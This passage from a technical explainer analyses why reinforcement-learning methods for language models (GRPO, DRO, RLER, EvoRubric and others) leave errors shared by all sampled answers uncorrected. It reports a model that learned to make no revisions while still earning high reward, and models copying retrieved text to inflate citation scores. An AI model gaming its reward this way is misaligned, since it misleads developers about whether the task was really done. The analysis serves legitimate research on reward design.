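They found the same pattern in language tasks. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the spread of a prompt's rewards before training correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed that prompt's average reward. For supervised learning, the correlation was 0.05.

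*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test of GRPO on unanimous prompts. The researchers selected 190 competition problems from the MATH dataset where 512 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were either all right or all wrong. When they trained on these problems, which they called Zero-Variance MATH, the advantages vanished. This left mainly the *KL penalty*, a separate term that discourages the model from drifting away from a reference version of itself, normally the one from before training. *ExTra* (2026) proves that this is the only term left in GRPO's objective when all rewards in a group are equal. The penalty cannot teach the model to solve a problem it has never solved. The result was predictable from the formula, so the experiment is mainly useful for showing that nothing else in the training procedure made up for the missing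 signal.

Training gains little more from prompts where nearly all answers agree. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, collected 2,147 problems that a model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary training on them raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6 to only 40.7 per cent. The researchers then had the model continue from the opening of one of its rare wrong answers to each problem, so that about half of its attempts failed. Training this way raised the score to 44.5 per cent, so the model could still learn from these problems, even though its ordinary attempts rarely exposed its mistakes.

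*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of training problems that the model always fails and the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence that unanimous failure holds training back, because a model that performs worse for any reason will also fail more problems on every attempt.

### Deleting a criterion that every answer fails

The advantages in the warfarin example stay the same if the developer removes C, and a short proof shows that this holds for any unanimous criterion. Let *W* be the sum of all the weights, so that answer *i* has the reward *R_i* = Σ *w_j x_ij* / *W*. Suppose criterion *c* has the same verdict *v* for every answer. Without it, the rewards are

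$$R_i' = \frac{W R_i - w_c v}{W - w_c} = \frac{W}{W - w_c}\,R_i - \frac{w_c v}{W - w_c}$$

Every new reward is the old one times a fixed positive number, minus a constant. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier, so the advantages are the same as before.

In the warfarin example, deleting C changes the rewards from 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 to 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33. The average rises from 0.41 to 0.54 and the standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.23, but the advantages are still +1.98, +0.54 and −0.90. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a method that deletes criteria at random, that dividing all the rewards in a group by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages. It therefore doesn't matter how a developer rescales the remaining weights.

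The result needs small adjustments for some variants. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so deleting C and rescaling the weights makes all its advantages a third larger but keeps their proportions the same. Many versions of GRPO add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so their advantages change by a negligible amount.

If the reward is not a weighted sum, a criterion that every answer fails can still affect the rewards. Yazdani and colleagues reward each answer with the level of quality that best explains its whole pattern of verdicts, so such a criterion can widen or narrow the gaps in reward between answers that differ on other criteria. But two answers with the same verdicts still get the same reward, so an answer that comes close to giving the warning gets no extra reward. A developer might also make C an absolute requirement and set the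 reward to zero whenever an answer fails it. This is worse while every answer fails C, because all the rewards are then zero and the model stops learning about the dose and the symptoms too.

When the reward is a weighted sum, training therefore neglects consistent errors in large part because it learns by comparing the model's own answers with each other, not because of selection.

Bay and Yearick mention a method that scores each answer against a constant instead of the group's average, so that eight failures all get a negative value. This helps little, because the model's own answers contain very little information about what a success would look like. The directions that would make each answer more likely average to zero over all the model's answers. If every answer fails, pushing equally against all of them therefore has no effect on average. If a small share *p* of answers would pass,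 the average direction of the failing answers is −*p*/(1 − *p*) times that of the passing ones. Pushing against the failures then does push towards success, but at a pass rate of 1 per cent, the push is only about a hundredth as strong as one that directly favours a passing answer.

### What can still change such a criterion

Training on other prompts can help, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If it learns to mention drug interactions when someone asks about antibiotics, it may begin to do so for painkillers. But the effect starts small when the pass rate is low. The gradient of a pass rate *p* is *p* times the average direction of the passing answers, so a small update changes the pass rate in proportion to its current value. A pass rate of 0.1 per cent has to double seven times to reach about 13 per cent.

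*RuACT* tracked 931 criteria that all eight answers had failed at the start. After 200 steps of plain GRPO, at least one of eight new answers passed in 35 per cent of cases. Sampling luck does not explain all of this, since drawing 32 new answers from the untrained model produced a pass on only 17 per cent of such criteria. But the criteria came from prompts in the training data, so the result mixes transfer from other prompts with lucky passes that training then reinforced. One pass in eight is also a lenient standard, and all eight new answers still failed on about two thirds of the criteria.

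Training on a narrow set of problems may not help at all with problems a model consistently fails. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also trained a model on one problem at a time, using 30 problems in all. Each resulting model scored zero on a set of test problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts.

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare pass. A proof in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) implies that, if the model stays the same, it takes an average of 1/(1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*) groups to get one with a pass, where *p* is the pass rate and *G* is the group size. For a pass rate of 0.1 per cent, this is about 125 groups of eight or 16 groups of 64. Both are roughly 1,000 answers, so a larger group produces the first pass at an earlier training step but does not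 reduce the number of answers needed. Long tasks can easily have pass rates this low. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. In *RuACT*, increasing the number of new answers from 32 to 64 raised the share of criteria with at least one pass from 17 to only 21 per cent.

A more direct remedy is a training signal that does not depend on comparing the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning, a good answer *y* contributes π(*y*)*R*(*y*)*s*(*y*) to the gradient, so its influence is proportional to how often the model already produces it. Supervised learning raises log π(*y*) directly, so its gradient is *s*(*y*), not scaled by π(*y*), even if the model would produce that answer only once in a million attempts.

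Razin and colleagues reached an average training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 with a supervised phase first. Larger learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not improve the result of reinforcement learning alone. When the supervised phase used 40 per cent of the usual training steps and only 1 per cent of the examples, the model later reached 96 per cent of the reward it got after a full supervised phase.

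*RuACT* works without written examples. It shows a copy of the model the criteria that every answer failed, then trains the original, which does not see them, to imitate the copy's token probabilities. This is a form of *distillation*, training one model to match another's outputs. For the patient on warfarin, a developer could either supply an answer that contains the bleeding warning or tell the copy that the warning is required. In both cases, someone must first notice that the warning is missing.

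## What happens when reference tokens are weighted by their variance?

A reference answer can contain the warning that every sampled answer omits. Xu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Direct Reasoning Optimization (DRO), which scores against a reference answer, for tasks with long answers. But DRO also compares scores within a group, and it gives more weight to the reference tokens on which those scores vary.

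### How a reference answer scores the reasoning

The models in question write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. For each prompt, DRO samples sixteen outputs and replaces the final answer in each with the reference answer. The model then computes the probability of each reference token *y_j*, given the prompt *q*, the sampled reasoning *c_i* and the reference tokens that come before it:

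$$p_{ij} = \pi(y_j \mid q, c_i, y_{<j})$$

Good reasoning should make the reference answer more probable. DRO combines the probabilities of the reference tokens into one reward, and GRPO makes the better-scoring reasoning more likely. Xu and colleagues distinguish the method from supervised learning because training never directly raises the probability of the reference tokens. A fact in the reference answer therefore affects training only if some samples of reasoning make it more probable than others do.

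An omitted warning may show up in very few reference tokens. Suppose the reference answer for the patient on warfarin is "Take paracetamol. Avoid ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding with warfarin." A model that never considers the interaction may give "Avoid" a low probability. But after "Avoid ibuprofen, which can cause serious", the word "bleeding" is easy to predict whatever the model's reasoning was.

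### Why a plain average hides the important tokens

Xu and colleagues sampled sixteen revisions of a paragraph from a scientific paper and ranked them by hand. Only three tokens in the reference revision had probabilities that varied appreciably with the reasoning: "gives", "existing" and a full stop. In one output, the reasoning correctly identified that an overview section had moved and adjusted the paragraph. In another, the reasoning stopped without solving the problem. Summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens ranked the second output above the first, because the better reasoning had made the token "2" less probable.

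They call this problem *dilution*. Suppose one informative token differs by δ between answers, while the other tokens fluctuate independently with a spread of σ₀. In an average over *t* tokens, the signal is δ/*t* and the noise is about σ₀/√*t*, so the standardised score is

$$z \approx \frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{t}}$$

Making the reference answer four times as long halves the score. But if the fluctuations are positively correlated, the noise stops shrinking as the answer gets longer, and the score falls in proportion to 1/*t*. In the data that Xu and colleagues inspected, typically only 2 to 3 per cent of reference tokens were informative. In legal contracts, the share was often less than 1 per cent.

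A simulation also tested DRO's reward on groups of sixteen outputs, with references of 25 to 750 tokens. Advantages from DRO's reward tracked the informative tokens better than advantages from a plain average did. But the simulation treats high-variance tokens as the informative ones, so it cannot show whether a token that never varied mattered.

### How strongly the weights select

DRO's reward for output *i* is

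$$r_i = \sum_j w_j\,\text{clip}(p_{ij}, \lambda_{\text{low}}, \lambda_{\text{high}}), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}$$

Here σ_*j* is the spread of token *j*'s probability across the group, and ω sets how much the spread counts. The clip replaces probabilities below about 0.05 with 0.05 and those above about 0.85 with 0.85.

The spread of a probability cannot exceed 0.5, so the largest possible ratio between two weights is e^(0.5ω). Xu and colleagues set ω between 1 and 2, which puts the maximum ratio between 1.6 and 2.7. References in their paragraph-revision data average 258 tokens. If eight of those tokens had a spread of 0.3 and the rest 0.01, even setting ω to 2 would raise the eight tokens' share of the weight only from 3.1 to 5.4 per cent.

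So the weights are a mild form of selection. Giving less weight to a token that never varies loses nothing, because a constant cancels within the group. The weights also help when success is rare. If one output in sixteen raises "Avoid" from 0.01 to 0.90, the token's spread is 0.22, and with ω = 2 its weight is about 1.5 times that of a constant token.

Xu and colleagues report that values of ω above 4 put the weight on a tiny set of tokens, sometimes a single one, which does not fit these numbers easily. In the formula, ω = 4 gives a maximum ratio between token weights of only 7.4, and a single token among 258 would need an ω of about 11 to carry half the weight. They list no rescaling of the spreads among their settings. Either they tried very high values, or their code does something that is not in the formula, in which case the selection is stronger than calculated here.

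### What the clip hides

Suppose seven of the eight outputs in a group give "Avoid" a probability of 0.01, and the eighth, whose reasoning briefly mentions the patient's other medicines, gives it 0.04. The lower clip raises all eight values to 0.05, so the token no longer distinguishes the outputs. If nothing else differed, GRPO would give the eighth output an advantage of +2.65 without the clip and zero with it.

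How much such progress counts depends on the scale of the reward:

| Change in a token's probability | Difference in log-probability | Difference in probability | Difference after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.04 to 0.16 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The three changes are equal on a log scale, but on the probability scale the first counts one twentieth as much as the last. Most of the neglect therefore comes from using probabilities, and the clip removes the small signal that remains. Even without the clip, a difference of 0.03 would hardly affect the ranking, because hundreds of other tokens also fluctuate. The clip blocks only gradual progress, since reasoning that clearly names the interaction would probably raise "Avoid" well above 0.05 at once.

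Xu and colleagues chose the probability scale and the clip to reduce noise. For tokens with a probability below 0.01, negligible changes in probability can move the logarithm anywhere from −4 to −25. After inspecting tens of prompts by hand, they concluded that such tokens usually reflect differences of style or format. This is plausible, since a model that would write "Stay away from ibuprofen" may give "Avoid" a low probability even though both wordings give the same advice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, also notes that rewards based on reference probability give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

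But even if most low-probability tokens are matters of style, the few that aren't may be the most important ones in the answer. A difference in wording and a missing fact can both produce a low probability in all sixteen outputs, so comparing the outputs can't distinguish them. Xu and colleagues could easily have overlooked such facts in their inspection, because they were looking for tokens whose probability varied with the quality of the output.

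Some evidence favours keeping the log scale. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on mathematics problems with short answers and on proofs and general instructions with long ones. Log-probability was the only reward that worked well in every setting. They point out that raising the probability of the correct answer from 0 to 0.01 adds little to a reward based on probability but makes a large difference to one based on log-probability.

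This doesn't show that DRO would do better with log-probabilities. On the long answers, the log-probability reward only matched supervised learning, and the reasoning nearly disappeared. For a small Llama model trained on proofs, the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. The update that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used also contains a term, absent from DRO, that directly raises the probability of the reference answer. They measured success on long answers by how probable the model made the reference, not by how good the model's own answers were.

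### Results on four datasets

Xu and colleagues tested DRO on four tasks. In ParaRev, the model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In RaR-Medicine, it answers medical questions. In ContractNLI, it decides whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention each of 17 statements, and in FinQA, it calculates a number from financial documents. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the first three tasks and a smaller model on FinQA.

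The scores for ParaRev and RaR-Medicine are the percentage of comparisons in which the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's. The ContractNLI score is macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the three possible verdicts, and the FinQA score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Training reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
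| None (untrained model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Rubric score | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 | – |
| DRO's token reward | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Token reward with rubric gates | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
| Full DRO, including a filter on prompts | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

The rubric baseline adds criteria during training, using the method from *DR Tulu*. On FinQA, full DRO came close to the 69.0 per cent reached by a model trained with a checker that rewarded correct answers.

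The token reward beat the plain average of probabilities on all four tasks. It led by 3.5 points on ParaRev, with 0.8 from clipping and 2.7 from the weights. On RaR-Medicine, clipping added 1.1 points and the weights 0.8. ParaRev has about 2,400 test paragraphs, so chance could move a win rate by about a point, and the gain from clipping there is uncertain. Xu and colleagues tested the upper and lower clips only together, so it is unclear whether ignoring very improbable tokens helped.

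The lead was smallest on FinQA, where reference answers average six tokens and dilution is hardly a problem. The gain in training speed was also smallest there. To match the best performance of the average-probability reward, the token reward needed 96 steps instead of 288 on ParaRev, 128 instead of 256 on RaR-Medicine, 208 instead of 320 on ContractNLI, and 320 instead of 384 on FinQA.

Xu and colleagues also trained the same model on the reference answers with supervised learning. The resulting model's win rate against the untrained model was 43.1 per cent on ParaRev and 49.7 per cent on RaR-Medicine. Supervised learning can raise the probability of something the model never writes, but imitating the whole reference answer did not improve its answers overall. These averages do not show whether the training corrected particular consistent errors.

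### The model that stopped revising

On ParaRev, training with the token reward alone sometimes produced a model that left the paragraph unchanged and still received high rewards. In one run, the randomness of the model's outputs fell almost to zero after a short period of exploration, and the model converged on making no revisions.

The reward allows this because DRO replaces the final answer with the reference before scoring, so it never scores the revision the model wrote. According to Xu and colleagues, when the model doesn't find effective edits, avoiding changes makes the reference answer most probable. This is presumably because a revised paragraph keeps much of the original wording. Once all sixteen outputs leave the paragraph unchanged, their rewards still differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of normal size. Training therefore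 continues as if some of the outputs were good, so comparison within the group helped to create a consistent error as well as leaving it uncorrected.

Adding a rubric score to the reward did not help. When Xu and colleagues weighted it equally with the token reward, the model collapsed in the same way and reached only 54.6 per cent on ParaRev. The rubric score probably cancelled out because answers that leave the paragraph unchanged all fail the same requirements.

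### Rubric gates

DRO instead uses rubrics to decide whether a group may update the model at all. This works as follows.

1. From the prompt and the reference answer, the model writes up to ten essential requirements in the form of yes-or-no questions. DRO checks that the reference answer meets them all.
2. The model judges each of the sixteen final answers against every requirement.
3. The *coverage gate* rejects the group if there is any requirement that no answer meets.
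4. The *consistency gate* takes the four answers with the highest token rewards and rejects the group unless each of them meets at least 60 per cent of the requirements.

A rejected group does not change the model, but its prompt stays in the training set. Rejecting the group avoids reinforcing the best-scoring of sixteen unchanged paragraphs. On ParaRev, the gates raised the win rate from 57.8 to 61.6 per cent.

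The coverage gate can catch an omission shared by all of the model's answers, which comparing those answers with each other would miss, because its requirements come from the reference answer. But all it does is reject the group. If the requirements for the patient on warfarin include the bleeding warning and all sixteen answers omit it, the model learns nothing from that group. Ordinary GRPO with a rubric would at least have taught it to state the dose and the symptoms.

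If one answer eventually includes the warning, the group can pass the coverage gate, but the gates do not rank answers. That answer gains an advantage only if its reasoning also makes the reference answer more probable than the other outputs do. Rejecting groups that fail the gate therefore prevents bad updates but does not teach the model to include the warning.

Even so, full DRO raised the share of requirements met on test prompts from 46.2 to 81.4 per cent on ParaRev, from 51.7 to 77.6 per cent on RaR-Medicine and from 76.3 to 87.2 per cent on ContractNLI. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so they don't separate the effect of the gates from that of the token reward. They also don't show whether the 22.4 per cent of requirements still unmet on RaR-Medicine are ones the model misses occasionally or every time.

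### Filtering out prompts with little variation

DRO also removes prompts on which the reference probabilities vary little. For each group, it averages the largest 10% of the reference tokens' spreads and rejects the group if that average is below a threshold that adjusts during training.

Rewards built from probabilities are almost never exactly equal within a group, as pass-or-fail rewards often are, so GRPO can magnify differences that are pure noise. Xu and colleagues found that training on the full unfiltered dataset led to collapse.

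Filtering the prompts once before training worked better than filtering them during training. The single filter kept roughly the top 10 per cent of prompts by variance and about 10 per cent of the rest, to preserve hard cases that filtering during training would have removed early. This left 18 per cent of the prompts in ParaRev, 16 per cent in RaR-Medicine and 12.5 per cent in FinQA. Training used 200 of the 330 prompts in ContractNLI, a much smaller dataset. Without the gates, filtering raised the token reward's win rate on ParaRev from 57.8 to 59.8 per cent.

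A prompt with a consistent error can pass the filter if the outputs vary on something else, such as the dose. But a rare success on one decisive token barely raises the filter's average. For a reference of 258 tokens, the filter averages 26 spreads. If one output in sixteen raises "Avoid" from 0.01 to 0.90, the spread is 0.22, which adds about 0.008 to that average. A prompt with no other informative variation would probably rank low, and about nine in ten low-ranked prompts never enter training. The filter can therefore remove prompts that could have rewarded a rare success, causing neglect that cancellation alone would not.

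### Methods that weight all reference tokens equally

Other methods that score reasoning against a reference answer do not select tokens by variance. In VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the reward *R_i* is the probability of the whole reference answer *y** after reasoning *z_i*. The update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \left[A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(z_i \mid x) + R_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y^* \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

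where *x* is the prompt and *A_i* is *R_i* minus the average reward of the other outputs. If all the rewards are equal, every *A_i* is zero, but the second term still raises the probability of the reference answer. VeriFree can therefore learn from a group in which all outputs score the same. The catch is that *R_i* multiplies this term, so at a probability of 0.01 the push is a hundredth of a normal supervised update.

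Zhou and colleagues chose this multiplier deliberately. If the reasoning concludes that seven apples remain but the correct answer is six, a full-strength update would train the model to answer "six" anyway. Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, update at full strength, so they can teach a very improbable answer, but they risk training the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

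VeriFree also works poorly with long references. If each of 258 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is less than two in a trillion. In experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the VeriFree reward led to almost no improvement on proofs.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. They give the example of a three-token reference whose probabilities change from 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product becomes five times as large, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. They regard the average's smaller response as an advantage, since the change in the first token may come from a synonym, but it could equally be the first sign that the model is learning a missing fact. In their tests on seven benchmarks, a model trained with RLPR averaged 53.6 per cent and one trained with VeriFree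 averaged 49.4 per cent.

RLPR can also make different rewards equal. It subtracts the score the reference answer gets without reasoning from the score it gets with reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. If none of the sampled reasoning improves on answering directly, all the rewards are zero, even if some samples came much closer than others. Like DRO, RLPR then filters out prompts whose rewards vary little, but it measures variation over the whole reference. Xu and colleagues combined this filter with their own token reward and got 58.6 per cent on ParaRev, compared with 59.8 using DRO's filter.

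### Selecting tokens in the reasoning

A different kind of selection applies to the reasoning itself. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measure how uncertain the model is at each position by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. Entropy is high when several tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about competition mathematics, about half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 per cent had an entropy above 0.672. Entropy tended to be high at words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning.

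Wang and colleagues then updated the model only on the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised scores on the AIME 2025 competition by 11.0 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 4.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way. Training only on the other 80 per cent of tokens gave much worse results. DRO uses the same technique but keeps 30 to 50 per cent of the reasoning tokens.

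This selection leaves out any wrong step that the model writes with near certainty, but ordinary training would barely have changed those steps either. Before choosing a token, the model computes a raw score for each candidate. The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.99, this gradient is only 0.01.

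Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Entropy* that very different sets of probabilities can have the same entropy, and that training only on high-entropy tokens can make a model's exploration aimless. They select the 10 per cent of tokens whose predicted probabilities deviate most from the average over the text. A token that the model is sure of can therefore qualify if the prediction is unusual for that text. On models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, their method raised the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts by an average of 4.6 per cent over three alternatives, including selection by entropy. But selecting a token does not by itself give the model any signal that the token is wrong. If every answer in a group contains the same mistaken step, the updates to that step still largely cancel.

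## What happens when rubric criteria are kept or dropped by their spread?

DRO's weights keep every token of the reference answer in the reward, even if some count for very little. Methods that prune a rubric go further and delete whole criteria. Several recent methods build on one such design, Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER). Shao and colleagues used RLER to train DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations.

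### How RLER's rubric buffer works

A long research question has many good answers, and a rubric written in advance can miss the differences between them. RLER therefore adds criteria during training. It keeps a *buffer* of criteria for each prompt, with a persistent part and an active part.

Before training, RLER searches the web for the prompt and passes the results to a language model, which writes the persistent criteria that stay in the rubric throughout. Each time the prompt comes up, training goes through four steps.

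1. The model in training writes several answers, each based on its own searches.
2. A second model, GPT-4.1, reads the answers, the search results and the existing criteria, and writes new criteria by contrasting the answers. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric does not yet cover. Negative criteria penalise common faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to score better on citations.
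3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and GRPO updates the model with the resulting rewards.
4. RLER deletes every active criterion with zero spread, ranks the rest by spread and keeps only the top *K*.

The deletion comes after the rewards are computed, so it does not affect the current update. Any harm would come when training returns to the prompt, which may happen only a few times. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* that one of the DR Tulu training runs went through its prompts only about 3.6 times.

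RLER never prunes the persistent criteria, which limits the risk. A web search about knee pain and warfarin would probably return pages on bleeding, so the warning might well be in the persistent set from the start. The spread rule therefore matters most for requirements that are discovered only during training.

RLER raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6 and its HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8. These gains come from the whole method, which also rewards good formatting, searching and citing, so they do not show how much the pruning contributed.

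### No signal, deleted or never written

An error that all the answers share can go uncorrected even when the rubric contains a criterion for it. While every answer omits the warning about bleeding, for example, they all score the same on that criterion, so it gives no signal. The problem is worse if the method has deleted the criterion, because a later answer that gives the warning then gains nothing from it, unless the generator happens to write the criterion again.

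The most serious case is a criterion that nobody wrote, because then neither the rewards nor the training records show the problem. Methods that write criteria from differences between answers are prone to this, since an omission common to all the answers produces no difference. When Ong and colleagues re-implemented RLER, they asked the generator for "criteria that distinguish the actual responses below, not generic checks". *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about storing insulin. The original rubric covered general storage conditions, and differences between the answers led to further criteria on how long particular formulations keep and how to handle particular devices. If no answer had mentioned devices, there would have been no reason to write a criterion about them.

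RLER is less exposed to this than the other methods. Its generator sees the search results, so it can identify a fact that the model retrieved but left out of every answer. Shao and colleagues also explicitly ask the generator for common faults. But if all eight answers copy text word for word, the negative criterion against copying scores the same on all eight, and RLER deletes it right after its first use. RLER would keep the criterion if only four of the answers copied.

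Ong and colleagues report a deletion of this kind. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on several tasks about understanding people, using frozen copies of the same model as generator and judge. One task was to decide whether a video clip contained a humorous punchline and to justify the answer in one to three sentences. In one clip, the speaker compared a packet of photons to a bullet travelling at the speed of light, and the correct label was "not humour". The second time this clip came up, the generator wrote three criteria that assumed it was funny. RLER deleted these criteria after all eight answers scored 0 on each of them.

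Deleting the criteria did no harm here because they were wrong. But RLER filters criteria only by the spread of their scores, so it would also have deleted three correct criteria with the same scores, including one for a warning that a patient needed.

### Why a first success ranks last

When one answer finally passes a criterion, that criterion is not deleted automatically, but it stays in the buffer only if its spread ranks high enough against the others. For eight answers scored pass or fail, criteria rank by spread as follows.

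| Answers that pass | Spread |
|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 5 of 8 | 0.48 |
| 2 or 6 of 8 | 0.43 |
| 1 or 7 of 8 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 |

When criteria are ranked by their spread across eight answers, those passed by only one answer or by seven tie for last among the contested ones. Suppose the prompt about knee pain has six contested criteria and the buffer has room for five active ones, the limit in Ong and colleagues' version. If between two and six answers pass each of five criteria, and only one answer passes the sixth by warning about bleeding, RLER drops the criterion for the warning and keeps the other five.

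The answer with the warning gets credit once, because RLER scores answers before it prunes criteria. But a single update usually changes a rare behaviour very little, so the model needs the same credit on later visits to the prompt. Unless the generator rewrites the criterion each time, that credit stops just after the model first gives the warning.

If the model gives the warning in 10 per cent of its answers, 81 per cent of groups of eight will contain it at most once, and in those groups the criterion is either deleted or ranked last.

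Ranking criteria by spread suits a developer who wants the largest effect from the next update, since a criterion's contribution grows with its spread. But it gives the same rank to a criterion that one of eight samples passes and a criterion that seven pass, although the model has far more to learn from the first. Raising both to eight passes would increase the pass rate by 88 percentage points on the first and 12 on the second. Ranking by failure rate would place the first criterion higher.

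Half marks don't solve the problem. Suppose four answers advise the patient to ask a pharmacist about interactions and get 0.5 for it, while the other four get 0. Half the answers are partly right, but the spread is only 0.25, lower than if one answer got full marks and the other seven got 0.

### Gentler rules for deletion

In EvoRubric, from Alibaba, one model learns both to answer prompts and to write criteria, while a frozen copy of its initial version checks that the criteria are valid. Each prompt has a fixed base rubric and a memory of up to ten further criteria. When a criterion in memory has zero spread, EvoRubric leaves it out of the score for that visit to the prompt. It retires the criterion only if every answer behaves as desired, so a criterion that every answer fails stays in memory and counts again once an answer passes. EvoRubric also removes the oldest criteria when the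 memory is full, so a criterion that every answer fails can still be lost.

EvoRubric is stricter when the model writes criteria. Part of the model's reward for writing criteria depends on the share of them that have some spread. Criteria that every answer fails lower that share, so training discourages the model from writing them.

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions by searching. Its criteria describe good search behaviour, such as how to phrase a query, and apply to all prompts. A new criterion's scores must have enough spread and must also correlate with whether the final answers are correct. The second condition brings ARBOR closer than RLER to what test theorists mean by discrimination.

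ARBOR retires a criterion after low variance on several consecutive uses, whether the model has mastered the behaviour or always fails at it. These uses are spread over different prompts, so one unanimous group is not enough to retire it. The judge also compares answers in pairs instead of passing or failing each one, so two poor searches can still get different scores. Using its existing criteria, ARBOR found differences in up to 42 per cent of the groups whose answers had all earned the same outcome reward. However, it writes no new criteria from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so features shared by all the answers in such a group don't become criteria this way.

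SERPO, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, gives weak criteria a period of grace. It adapts a model to a set of prompts without any reference answers, and for each prompt it stores earlier answers in three archives, labelled Good, Normal and Bad. The usefulness of a criterion is

$$d = 4\,\text{Var}(z) \times a$$

where *z* is the criterion's score on the stored answers and *a* measures how well those scores agree with the order of the archives. The value of *a* runs from 0 to 1, and so does 4 Var(*z*). A criterion that every stored answer fails has no variance, so *d* is zero. SERPO puts the least useful criteria on a list for removal and deletes one only if it stays there for three rounds in a row. If it leaves the list, the count starts again.

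Three rounds of eight make 24 answers. If the model gives the warning 5 per cent of the time, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one of the 24 contains it. But SERPO benefits only if it stores that answer, and it adds at most three answers per round to the archives. Wang and colleagues also observe that rewarding the claims most answers agree on leaves out whatever all the answers omit. SERPO's own criteria have the same limit, because they come from contrasts between stored answers.

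*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does the most to preserve criteria that the model fails. It replaces a criterion only when every answer gets full marks on it, and keeps those with uniformly low scores because they may point to a requirement the model has not met.

| Method | If every answer passes a criterion | If every answer fails it |
|---|---|---|
| RLER (active criteria) | Deletes it at once | Deletes it at once |
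| EvoRubric | Retires it | Keeps it in memory without scoring it |
| ARBOR | Retires it after repeated low variance | Retires it after repeated low variance |
| SERPO | Deletes it after three rounds on the list | Deletes it after three rounds on the list |
| RARE | Makes it eligible for replacement | Keeps it |

Even a rule that drops only mastered criteria can drop one too early if the group is small. Tian and colleagues took random subsets of their groups of eight answers and checked how often every answer in a subset got full marks when some answer in the full group did not. The rate was 13.2 per cent for subsets of four and 4.7 per cent for subsets of six.

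### Does selecting for spread improve the model?

The best evidence for choosing criteria by their spread comes from EvoRubric. Guan and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. Without feedback on how well criteria distinguish between responses, the model's HealthBench score fell from 45.13 to 38.92, the largest drop from removing any component. That erased nearly all of the method's advantage over training with a fixed rubric, which scored 38.89. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, removing the feedback lowered the score from 53.75 to 51.11.

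The likely reason is that a generator that isn't rewarded for finding differences writes many criteria the model already meets, which add no training signal. The result therefore supports seeking contrast. It is weaker evidence about consistent errors, because a HealthBench score averages over many criteria and can rise while the model still fails some of them every time.

Another comparison by Guan and colleagues offers weak evidence of this. Human raters compared answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the EvoRubric model overall to two models trained with criteria from a separate generator, but more often favoured the other two on completeness. Omissions make answers less complete, but selection by spread may not explain the result, because the other two models were also trained with evolving criteria.

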